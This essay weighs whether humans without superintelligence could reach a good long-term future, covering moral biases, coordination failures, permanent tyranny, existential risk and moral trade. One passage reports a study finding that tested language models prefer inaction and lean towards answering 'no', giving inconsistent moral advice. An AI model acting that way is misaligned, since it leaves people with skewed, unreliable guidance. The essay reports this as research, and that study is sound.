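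Presentation seems to matter a great deal to whether people take scale into account. Chung (2025), in *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, showed people high-quality presentations about the Amazon rainforest and asked how much they would pay to protect 20% or 50% of it. Their offers depended on the amount protected, and an ordinary video worked as well as virtual reality. But nobody has found a way to reliably make people sensitive to scale. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their main analysis was ambiguous about whether people's responses depended on the size of the spill.

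Each shopper in the bird study saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, one of its authors, later pointed out that this is a harder test than people face in a market, where they can compare alternatives. Carson reports that people who see several quantities side by side almost always offer more money for larger quantities. Institutions can show decision-makers such comparisons, and they can do the arithmetic without relying on anyone's feelings about 200,000 birds. So it seems that ordinary tools could largely overcome this weakness, if people care enough about the result to use them.

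It also isn't always a mistake to pay only slightly more for a much larger benefit. Households have limited budgets, and on moral views that put an upper limit on value, another galaxy of happy people may add very little. But someone who offers $25 to save 2,000 birds is far from any such limit.

### Do experts do better?

A civilisation might also leave its hardest moral questions to specialists, such as philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas changed their verdicts about as much as it changed other people's.

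*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes their larger follow-up experiment on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. In one case, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Some participants read that they could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read the same options described as deaths, so either 600 people would certainly die or there was a three-in-four chance that all 800 would. Everyone also read a similar case about a nuclear accident, where those who had the lives-saved version of the disease case read about deaths, and vice versa.

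Since only the wording differs, a consistent person should choose the same option either way. But in the first of the two cases they read, 79% of the philosophers took the gamble when the options were described as deaths, compared with 32% when the options were described as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

The experiment also included two versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can save them only by pushing a hiker into its path. The share of participants who judged the two actions equally good or bad was 24% among those who read about the switch first and 45% among those who read about the push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that the order affected philosophers less.

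Half the participants were told to think carefully and consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the wording and order of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they had stable opinions about them, were no less affected.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the answers to the disease problem may be rational. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have affected the second case people read as much as the first, but it had less effect on the second. They would also expect experts to know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

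The larger experiment did not replicate part of their earlier work. In 2012, the order of the cases seemed to affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. After seeing the cases in one order, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% after seeing them in the other. In the larger experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. So there is good evidence that irrelevant details affect philosophers' verdicts on particular cases, but much less evidence that such details affect their general principles.

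Principles probably matter more for the long run. Philosophers normally settle a question by comparing cases, publishing their arguments and waiting for rivals to find the inconsistencies, not by answering it once in a minute or two. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that their result surprised them. They still suspect that the very best experts would resist these effects, though they have found no evidence of it. Nobody has tested what a whole profession would conclude after a thousand years of argument.

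### Was abolition an accident?

People have corrected deep moral mistakes before, which is the best evidence that they can. Slavery was normal for thousands of years and is now illegal almost everywhere. Women have gained rights that most societies denied them, and democracy is now so widely respected that most dictatorships claim to be democratic.

The philosopher Michael Huemer uses this history to argue for moral realism in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016). He argues that over the centuries, opinion in many cultures has become more liberal on slavery, torture, conquest, the treatment of women and much else. So many changes in the same direction are unlikely to be a coincidence, and Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people are slowly discovering moral truths. In each generation, some people see past the prejudices of their time and gradually persuade the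 rest. If he is right, unassisted humans can expect to keep improving for as long as they can think and argue freely.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill concludes that slavery could quite easily have survived and might still have been widespread today. It was still profitable when Britain turned against it, and the campaign for abolition owed a great deal to a small group of Quakers. Britain then pressed many other countries to give up the slave trade, so their decisions are weaker evidence of a general human tendency to reject slavery than if each had reached the same conclusion independently.

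Forethought suggests several explanations for moral change that don't involve discovering the truth. Liberal values may have spread by luck, and might not have prevailed if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. They may have spread because they suit industrial economies, where societies that give people freedom and education tend to grow richer. Or countries that trade with each other may have found it safer and easier to share morals. We should also expect to approve of modern values whether or not they are correct, because we learned our values from modern societies.

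Forethought worries that the economic pressure towards liberal values would disappear once AI had made human labour worthless. This worry applies less to unassisted humans, who might still need educated workers to run their economy. But they apparently have narrow AI and could copy uploaded workers, so the pressure might not last for them either.

People whose moral views count past changes as progress can also find examples of decline. On the total view, more happy people make the world better, so the trend towards smaller families may have been an enormous loss. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. The growth of factory farming and of American prisons is also hard to reconcile with steady improvement.

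The abolition of slavery is strong evidence that ordinary people can recognise a terrible wrong that most of their ancestors accepted, and give up something profitable to end it. It is much weaker evidence that they were bound to do so, or that they would eventually recognise every other wrong. One reversal could be luck, and even if people can learn from moral mistakes, they might do so only when the victims can speak up.

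### Would people come to aim at the good?

Great futures could be rare among all possible futures and still be likely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. Forethought therefore asks whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to understand what makes a future good and care enough to bring it about. Some readers of its drafts thought that even a world dictator would probably discover what was best and do it.

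For this to work, people have to want more than particular things that happen to be good. A woman who fights racism because she hates it may do a lot of good. To count as aiming at the good in Forethought's sense, she must also be willing to change course if she learns that something else matters more. Forethought sees little sign that most people think like this. They mostly want more of the things they like, including their own power.

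People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but this agreement may be misleading because all three are useful for almost any purpose. It could end once people can design new minds and have to decide whether to fill space with happiness machines.

Forethought also thinks people agree partly because they have done so little moral reflection. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

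Superintelligent advisers might not solve this, because people don't have to listen to them. Forethought gives the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present. That person may suspect that, after countless years of moral reflection, they would see no justification for putting their partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway. Some people would ask for advice only within the limits of a religion or ideology they had already chosen, much as politicians hire advisers who share their outlook.

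Wealth might make people more generous, since most want only a limited amount for themselves. But the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away only around $50 billion. Technology could also create new selfish uses for money, such as making more and more happy copies of yourself.

People who care about the distant future might gain influence over time, because they save more and may have more children. Forethought fears that the most important decisions will come too early for this to matter. Humans without superintelligence might have enough time, but people who care about the distant future can still serve a bad ideology.

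People could also do good while pursuing their own interests, as Adam Smith's butcher and baker do when they provide our dinner. Forethought doubts that this would be enough to reach one of the best futures. Selfish people have no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and they might well create digital servants who are useful to them but miserable.

These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic. He had thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% and then settled on 5 to 10%. But most of his hope comes from moral trade, in which people with different values strike bargains, rather than from everyone coming to agree.

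Forethought was considering a world with superintelligence, but most of its doubts also apply to humans without it. Such humans might even agree more easily, because people whose minds all stay close to the present human level have fewer ways to grow apart, though they could all agree on the wrong thing. If people's wishes diverge more the longer they reflect, a friendly superintelligence that followed CEV would have fewer shared wishes to act on.

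### Better reasoning and better values

More intelligence would fix some of these faults. Williams imagines two anti-Semites who would take part in the same atrocity, one because he falsely believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy, and the other because he falsely believes that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus. A much better reasoner would discover that there was no conspiracy, and would presumably notice that saving 200 of 800 people is the same outcome as letting 600 die. But it is not obvious that any amount of arithmetic or evidence about the world would change the mind of someone whose basic values were cruel.

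Forethought suspects that much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes, or from errors in logic that people would admit once someone pointed them out. A superintelligence could be extremely good at correcting these errors. What would happen to the remaining disagreement depends on whether there are moral truths to discover.

If there are such truths, Conitzer is probably right that a superintelligence would have a better chance than we do of finding them. But people might not act on them. Some realists think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If so, people might refuse to learn truths that would demand great sacrifices. Other realists think a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care. In that case everyone might learn the truth and ignore it, the way many people accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

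People might also hate the moral truth, as Conitzer warned. A friendly superintelligence would reach the morally best future only if people would ideally want that future. An AI built to follow the moral truth regardless of people's views might do better by the moral realist's standard, but it wouldn't be friendly in Soares's sense.

On an anti-realist view, there are no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or wants. In one version, the best future for you is the one you would prefer after reflecting in the way you would like to. A superintelligence could still help enormously by correcting your factual mistakes and working out what your preferences imply. But it couldn't discover that your way of reflecting was right and your neighbour's was wrong.

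Forethought thinks reflection would leave far too many choices open for everyone to make them the same way. Even two people who cared only about pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has ever had, and on which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They would also have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far to follow an argument.

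For an anti-realist, the human future could go wrong by our standards without anybody making a mistake. Over a million years, people might carefully reason their way to values that we would find repulsive even if we reflected for a long time. A friendly superintelligence could prevent this by acting on what people today would ideally want, although their descendants might reasonably ask why people today should have the final say.

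*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This result is easy to misread, because the ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers, and developers train such systems partly to produce answers that people like.

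In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that the AI systems they tested had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so they could give opposite advice when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers traced this inconsistency partly to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same sort of fault in philosophers.

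Both studies used systems that are now well out of date, and newer ones may be more consistent. A superintelligence might be perfectly consistent, but neither consistency nor the ability to persuade everyone would show that its moral advice was right. Mathematicians can check an AI's proof by computer, but nobody has an equivalent test for moral advice. If a superintelligence reached a conclusion that people found appalling, they would have no independent way to tell whether it understood something they had missed or simply had different values.

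## Testing the limits of human coordination

People could correct every fault in their moral reasoning and still not get the future they wanted, because the outcome also depends on what everyone else does. So far, people have recovered from failures to cooperate, usually within a few generations, which is a very short time for a civilisation with millions of years ahead of it. Whether one of these failures could be permanent therefore matters more to Soares's claim than how often they happen.

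### Agreeing on the goal and still missing it

In a collective-action problem, each party does better by looking after itself, whatever the others do, but when they all do so, they end up worse off than if they had all held back. Suppose two groups of settlers, A and B, share a star system, and each must decide whether to build weapons. The first number in each pair is group A's payoff, and the second is group B's.

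| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. So A does better by arming either way, and so does B, although both would rather hold back together and get 3 each than arm together and get 2 each. Both groups are right about which outcome is better, and cleverer leaders with the same payoffs might still arm.

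People escape from such traps by changing the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for arming makes holding back the better choice whatever the other group does. Repetition can also help if each group would arm for good once the other had cheated. Cheating then gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, so it leaves a group worse off when it expects more than one further round. But someone has to impose the penalty, and both groups have to be able to see who cheated.

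Coordination usually gets harder as more parties are added. Suppose each of 100 countries can pay 10 to produce a benefit of 100, shared equally among all of them. A country that acts alone gets back 1, for a net loss of 9, although each country would gain 90 if they all paid.

### Minds made for small groups

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology can't cope with global problems. For most of our history, people lived in small groups with simple tools, and could affect only those around them and the near future. They evolved strong feelings for relatives and neighbours, distrust of strangers and little concern for the distant future. People also feel guiltier about harm they cause than about good they fail to do, and they feel less responsible when many others contribute to the harm.

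Climate change triggers hardly any of these feelings. One driver adds a tiny amount to a harm that billions of people cause together, and many of the victims live far away or haven't been born. In a democracy, the same drivers elect the government, so Persson and Savulescu doubt that voters will accept large enough sacrifices. They also worry about weapons of mass destruction, because it is much easier to kill people than to save them. Modern science has widened that gap so far that a handful of people might one day be able to kill millions, even if everyone else were decent.

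Their remedy is to look for ways to make people more altruistic and just, including drugs or genetic changes if these turn out to be safe and effective. It isn't clear whether Soares's unassisted humans could use it. Bensinger ruled out drastic improvements in reasoning. Making people more altruistic isn't an improvement in reasoning, but people with greatly altered feelings wouldn't quite have present-day minds.

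The philosopher John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that there is no virtue in doing what one must, so people need the freedom to do wrong. His objection is to moral enhancement as a remedy, so Persson and Savulescu could still be right about the problem. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell dispute their account of the problem in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that hostility to outsiders is largely a response to harsh conditions, such as disease and conflict between groups, and that people who grow up in safety can develop much more inclusive moralities. If so, we can't infer from our origins in small bands how far human concern can extend.

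Institutions can also get people to cooperate when their feelings don't. A driver who pays a fuel tax emits less without feeling guilty. Persson and Savulescu can reply that voters still have to want the tax, so it helps to look at which agreements people have managed to make.

### What people have managed so far

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain couldn't reach Moscow and, by some accounts, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. The lack of a nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding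 one for 80 years would still have been about 45%.

Governments cut the world's nuclear stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. They have done worse on the climate. In 1992 they agreed to prevent dangerous interference with it, but by 2024 yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by more than 60%.

Countries have protected the ozone layer much more effectively than the climate. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country in the United Nations eventually joined, they have phased out nearly 99% of the controlled chemicals. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes much of this success to the treaty's design. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which worked like the penalty for arming, and richer members helped poorer ones with the cost. Ozone depletion was also an easier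 problem than climate change, because few companies made the chemicals and they could develop substitutes.

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against it during the Cold War, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared it eradicated. The incentives mostly favored cooperation, since each country wanted to be rid of the disease for its own sake and could stop vaccinating once it was gone everywhere.

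People can sometimes coordinate without a government or a treaty. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and water for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. Successful groups tended to make their own rules, watch one another and punish first offences lightly. But Ostrom also described commons that failed. The groups she studied had at most about 15,000 members, who often expected their children to inherit the same land.

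People seem able to cooperate very well when they can see who is cheating and respond soon. Settlers spread across a galaxy could do neither, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A group on one side could break an agreement long before anyone on the other side found out. But groups so far apart would also have less need for an agreement.

### A technology that ruins whoever finds it

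Humanity has survived all its failures to cooperate so far, but a new technology could make such a failure fatal. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. We have drawn many that are useful and some that do both good and harm, but never a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons happen to need materials that are very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

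He hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, we will eventually develop a capability that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we change how the world is governed. No state can now reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, no global authority can solve collective-action problems between states, and some people would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. To survive a black ball, the world might need far more intrusive policing and much stronger global government.

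In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls such discoveries "recipes for ruin" and thinks people will probably find one eventually if present institutions continue. A recipe's danger depends partly on the order of discovery, since a new pathogen does less harm to a population that is already immune. If superintelligence weren't approaching, Nielsen would probably leave the problem to future generations, because people have handled the dangers of technology surprisingly well. He expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of these recipes. Humans without it would therefore have an advantage over the next few centuries, but probably not over a million years, because slower researchers would eventually find the same recipes.

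### A government that never falls

The strong global government that might save people from a black ball could also become a tyranny that nobody can remove. The economist Bryan Caplan, summarising his work on this danger for Econlib (2005), points out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks succession is the weak point. A regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it, but it has to expose them to outside influences to keep up with freer rivals. He therefore most fears world government, which would remove the rivals, and any technology that helps with succession.

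In his 2008 chapter, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, also considers permanent tyranny unlikely, because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. A reader of Caplan's post was less reassured, and gave ancient Egypt as an example of how long such a state can last without outside pressure to change.

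MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that technology could soon remove these obstacles. Many of his examples need AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. For example, a government could write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and put that AGI in charge of robot soldiers and police. It could keep copies of the original AGI in several places and reload one from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted from that goal.

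Soares's humans can't do this, but they can apparently upload minds, which might be enough. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That regime would have no succession problem, and nobody in it would need to be cleverer than Stalin. Rulers who could design their future subjects might not need secret police, because they could create people who liked the regime.

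A government needn't achieve all this at once. If it can secure its power for ten years, it can use that time to prepare for the next twenty, and those twenty to prepare for the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A tyranny becomes permanent only if its rulers keep reducing their risk of losing power. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk. Its chance of never falling is then about 81%. If the risk instead stayed at 10% every ten years, the regime would have only about a one in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

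### The freedom to leave

Soares's optimism about unassisted humans depends on pilgrims always being able to leave a failing society, because he fears that humanity would otherwise get permanently stuck in a bad one. If they can leave, not every group has to avoid bad government, as long as some do and go on to settle more stars. If ten settlements each had an independent 50% chance of getting permanently stuck, the chance of all ten getting stuck would be about one in a thousand. The threat of leaving might also make rulers behave better.

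But some dangers, such as an ideology that all the settlers carried with them, could ruin every settlement together. If a quarter of the total danger were of this kind, founding more settlements wouldn't reduce that quarter. Settlers also need somewhere to go, which becomes harder to find once other people have claimed every star within reach.

The pilgrims also have to be able to defend themselves. Forethought thinks it plausible that star systems will be much easier to defend than to conquer. That would protect the pilgrims from the government they had escaped, but it would also protect that government from conquest, which is one way bad regimes have ended. Whoever claimed the most stars at the beginning might keep them forever.

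Bostrom's worry conflicts with Soares's condition. Letting people disappear into space and do as they liked would be reckless if a small group could build something that threatened every other settlement. If no group could, distance would provide much of the safety that Bostrom wants from policing. Soares's condition is therefore most plausible if no weapon works well between stars, which nobody can know yet.

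The condition also has to hold early, while nearly everyone still lives on one planet. Soares says a lot depends on whether people destroy or permanently cripple themselves before they develop the means to prevent it.

### Small risks over long periods

If the chance of permanent disaster is p every year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column of the table is within the range of dates when Hanson and colleagues expect our descendants to meet aliens.

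| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1 million years | 500 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 61% |

Soares gives humans who keep control of the reachable universe only about a 15% chance of ending up with something worse than Pretty Good. If all of that were the risk of a permanent disaster, spread evenly over 500 million years, it would be about one chance in three billion each year. Nobody thinks our present risk is near that low, so Soares has to assume it will fall greatly.

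In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises that assumption. He starts with a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and has the same risk r of ending in extinction. The expected number of further centuries is then (1 − r)/r, which is four at a risk of 20% per century and 999 at 0.1%.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster over the next hundred years, including a one in ten chance from misaligned AI. Soares's simulator removes the AI risk, leaving roughly 7%. If that risk stayed constant each century, unassisted humans could expect to last about 13 more centuries, which is hardly long enough to settle the nearest stars.

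People who give such high figures usually expect the danger to pass, a view that Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If a 20% risk per century lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, humanity can expect about 640 more centuries, but only about 110 if the dangerous period lasts for ten. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false, and examines three reasons for believing it.

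One proposed reason the risk would fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by the factor of hundreds or thousands that the hypothesis requires. One of the virtues Ord hopes for is unity. If a country with 5% of the world's people acted for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to it.

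Another argument is that people will buy more safety as they get richer. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, extra consumption becomes less valuable while people have more to lose, so a society that spends optimally eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the hypothesis. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Countries also don't spend optimally, since each would prefer the others to pay, as in the example with 100 countries.

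Thorstad also doubts that settling space would help enough. It would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord put the risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand per century. Most of the one-in-six total risk that Ord estimated comes from misaligned AI and engineered diseases, which could spread from planet to planet. This objection is weaker against Soares, because the simulator blocks the AI, and people who had settled other stars would have years of warning about a disease.

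*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) criticizes a common way of valuing efforts to prevent extinction, which treats surviving one danger as though it secured the whole future and leaves out the background risk in every later century. It would be easy to make the same mistake about humans without superintelligence by assuming they are safe once they get through the twenty-first century.

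These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall, but they don't show that it will stay constant. Someone who is 90% sure that it will stay at 20% per century, and otherwise expects it to fall to 0.1%, should expect about 104 more centuries, nearly all of them due to the 10% chance that the risk falls.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out one other argument, that AI could end the dangerous period by giving a single system control over the risks. By definition, humans without superintelligence can't end it this way. If Thorstad is right about all the other arguments, friendly superintelligence looks much better by comparison, provided it would keep the risk close to zero for millions of years.

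### Help with keeping promises

The two groups of settlers could both hold back if each could check on the other and trust its promises. Inspectors and satellites already do some of this checking for arms treaties. Forethought describes a much stronger kind of treaty, in which two countries build all their military and police AI to obey the agreement and let each other verify this. They would have to understand an AI's inner workings well enough to be sure what it would do, which MacAskill thinks is possible in principle. Both might gain by avoiding a war or an economic conflict. But if they made the treaty permanent and later regretted it, they might be unable to leave it.

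A single friendly superintelligence could go further by sending copies of itself with every group of settlers. It couldn't send messages faster than light, but the copies could keep to an agreement without hearing from one another for 100,000 years. Several superintelligences with competing owners would have to bargain first, and might fail for the same reasons people do.

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can help people reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine on thousands of people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and picked a winner. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system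 wrote a new version. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the mediators were other participants, and professionals might have done better.

A larger trial followed in 2025 in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where nearly 8,000 residents proposed and voted on ideas for the area's next 25 years. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the results. More than 2,000 of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them.

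People agree on an encouraging amount, but nobody in either trial had to keep a promise that required sacrifice. Countries have agreed for decades that they should limit climate change, and most of the difficulty has been getting them to do it. These trials are therefore better evidence that AI could help people find a bargain than that it could make them keep one.

### Moral trade and threats

People who never come to share values might still get most of what they want by trading. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about preventing litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return, both think the world has improved. On a much larger scale, people who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy within reach to total utilitarians.

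People with different values could also create something that satisfies both sides. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values mostly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. And if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority who cared a great deal could pay the majority to treat those minds well.

Unassisted humans can make such trades too, but Forethought expects superintelligence to make many more possible. Each person could have a huge number of AI delegates looking for bargains, and unbreakable contracts would replace trust.

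Trade works badly between people who each want as many resources as possible for one particular purpose. If the best use of a galaxy on one view is nearly worthless on another, the people who hold them can do little better than divide the galaxies. Similar views may be no easier to reconcile, since two believers who want to fill space with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. The outcome then depends heavily on how much the people with the best values own to begin with, and if a few people hold all the power, those values may not be represented at all. Under majority rule, voters might also ban something they care little about but a minority thinks is the most valuable thing in the universe.

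The ability to make binding promises also makes threats believable. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob loses either way, and from his point of view the world would have been better without Alice. The people with the best values may be especially easy to exploit, since they care most about the victims and may be least willing to make threats themselves.

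Even a few threats that people carried out could ruin the future on many moral views, including those that give suffering extra weight. If a small but meaningful share of resources went to threats, Forethought thinks a mostly-great future would be likely on only one kind of view, which weighs good and bad together, gives bad things little extra weight and puts an upper limit on value. If people could prevent threats altogether, trade could also produce a mostly-great future on the other views that have an upper limit. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

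Unassisted humans threaten one another as well, but they often back down, because carrying out a threat would usually harm them too and they can change their minds. A superintelligence might be able to bind itself to carry out a threat, and then it could not avoid disaster by backing down.

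## Asking whether unassisted humans could get there slowly

People can take their time if they can avoid a permanent disaster. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, but Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that we lose only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year. A civilisation that spent a million years preparing would lose about 0.02% of it, unless aliens took more in the meantime. So if a friendly superintelligence only did the same things sooner, humanity could do without one and lose very little of the future's value. Leaving aliens aside, Soares's view holds only if some achievements would stay out of reach of present-day minds however long people worked at them.

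### Running out of inventions

Soares bases his case on the limits of human working memory. A person who can hold fewer than ten items in mind has to break any larger problem into pieces, and may never notice a pattern that appears only when all the pieces are considered together. He also sees intelligence as a general ability to solve problems, so he expects more of it to help with almost everything people want to achieve. But he concedes that humans could do much of a superintelligence's work "the long way", so his claim depends on the part they could never do.

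The reader who suggested raising intelligence by a few points per generation thought a million years would be enough to reach the limits of physically possible technology. People have invented an enormous amount in the past two hundred years. Invention would eventually slow down as less remained to be discovered, but the reader expected growing intelligence and better tools to make up for this until humanity was close to those limits. Since Bensinger rules out large gains in intelligence, it would have to be mostly better tools that made up for the slowdown. But if Hanson is right about when we will meet aliens, people have hundreds of millions of years to make this progress.

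This argument works only if technology can't keep improving forever. Vinding argues in *What might we infer about optimized futures?* that there are probably ultimate limits, even if we are wrong about where they lie, and that the opposite view is a stronger claim with less evidence behind it.

Bensinger replied that humans, especially fast-running uploads, would reach the limits of the technology they can understand and build long before the million years were up. He expects those limits to be much lower than those of a mind that could picture millions of complex machines at once and try out millions of possible connections between them. People who had stopped advancing might be unable to tell whether better technology was impossible or just beyond their abilities.

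In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent biological species capable of starting a technological civilisation. Evolution raised our ancestors' intelligence gradually, and civilisation began soon afterwards by evolutionary standards, so we should expect to be near the minimum. If he is right, much greater intelligence is probably possible. But we might still be able to achieve slowly whatever a more intelligent species could. A slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough memory and time. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that, similarly, people can understand anything that any other mind could, once tools make up for their lack of speed and memory.

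The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He suggests that the link between the brain and consciousness may be beyond humans, just as some things a monkey can grasp are beyond a rat. Deutsch has to explain why such limits stop with humans, and can point to language and writing, which no other animal has. The difficulty for McGinn is explaining how we could tell a question we can't answer from one we haven't answered yet.

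### Time, numbers and the individual mind

Some problems are hard only because they take a long time. William Shanks, an English amateur mathematician, spent years calculating π by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873. A computer can now do this almost instantly, but Shanks had the ability to do it too, given enough time and someone to check his work. Nobody discovered until the 1940s that he had made a mistake and that every digit after the 527th was unreliable. A civilisation that solves problems slowly also has to catch its errors faster than it makes them.

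Other problems take more work than one person can do in a lifetime. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Their proof fills more than 10,000 pages, and they closed its last serious gap in 2004, two decades after some of them announced it was finished. Probably no individual could have written it all, but each contributor could understand a part and rely on the others for the rest.

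The clearest example of a limit of the individual mind comes from another species. A billion chimpanzees could work for a million years without proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nobody can give an equally clear human example, because any problem people have solved is within their reach, and an unsolved problem may only need more time.

More people and more time can substitute for better minds mainly when a problem can be solved one part at a time. Suppose a discovery needs ten ideas, and each researcher has a one in a thousand chance per year of thinking of any particular idea. If people can recognise each idea as useful and write it down, they will collect all ten after about 3,000 person-years on average. If the ideas seem worthless until one researcher has all ten in the same year, the chance of success is 1 in 10³⁰ per person-year. Ten billion people working for a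 million years supply only 10¹⁶ person-years, so they would almost certainly fail.

People are good at finding ways to divide problems into parts. No engineer can keep billions of transistors in mind, but engineers design chips that contain them by splitting each chip into parts that do simple jobs. This is some evidence for Deutsch's view. It is weaker evidence about the machines Bensinger imagines, since engineers may consider only designs that people can divide up.

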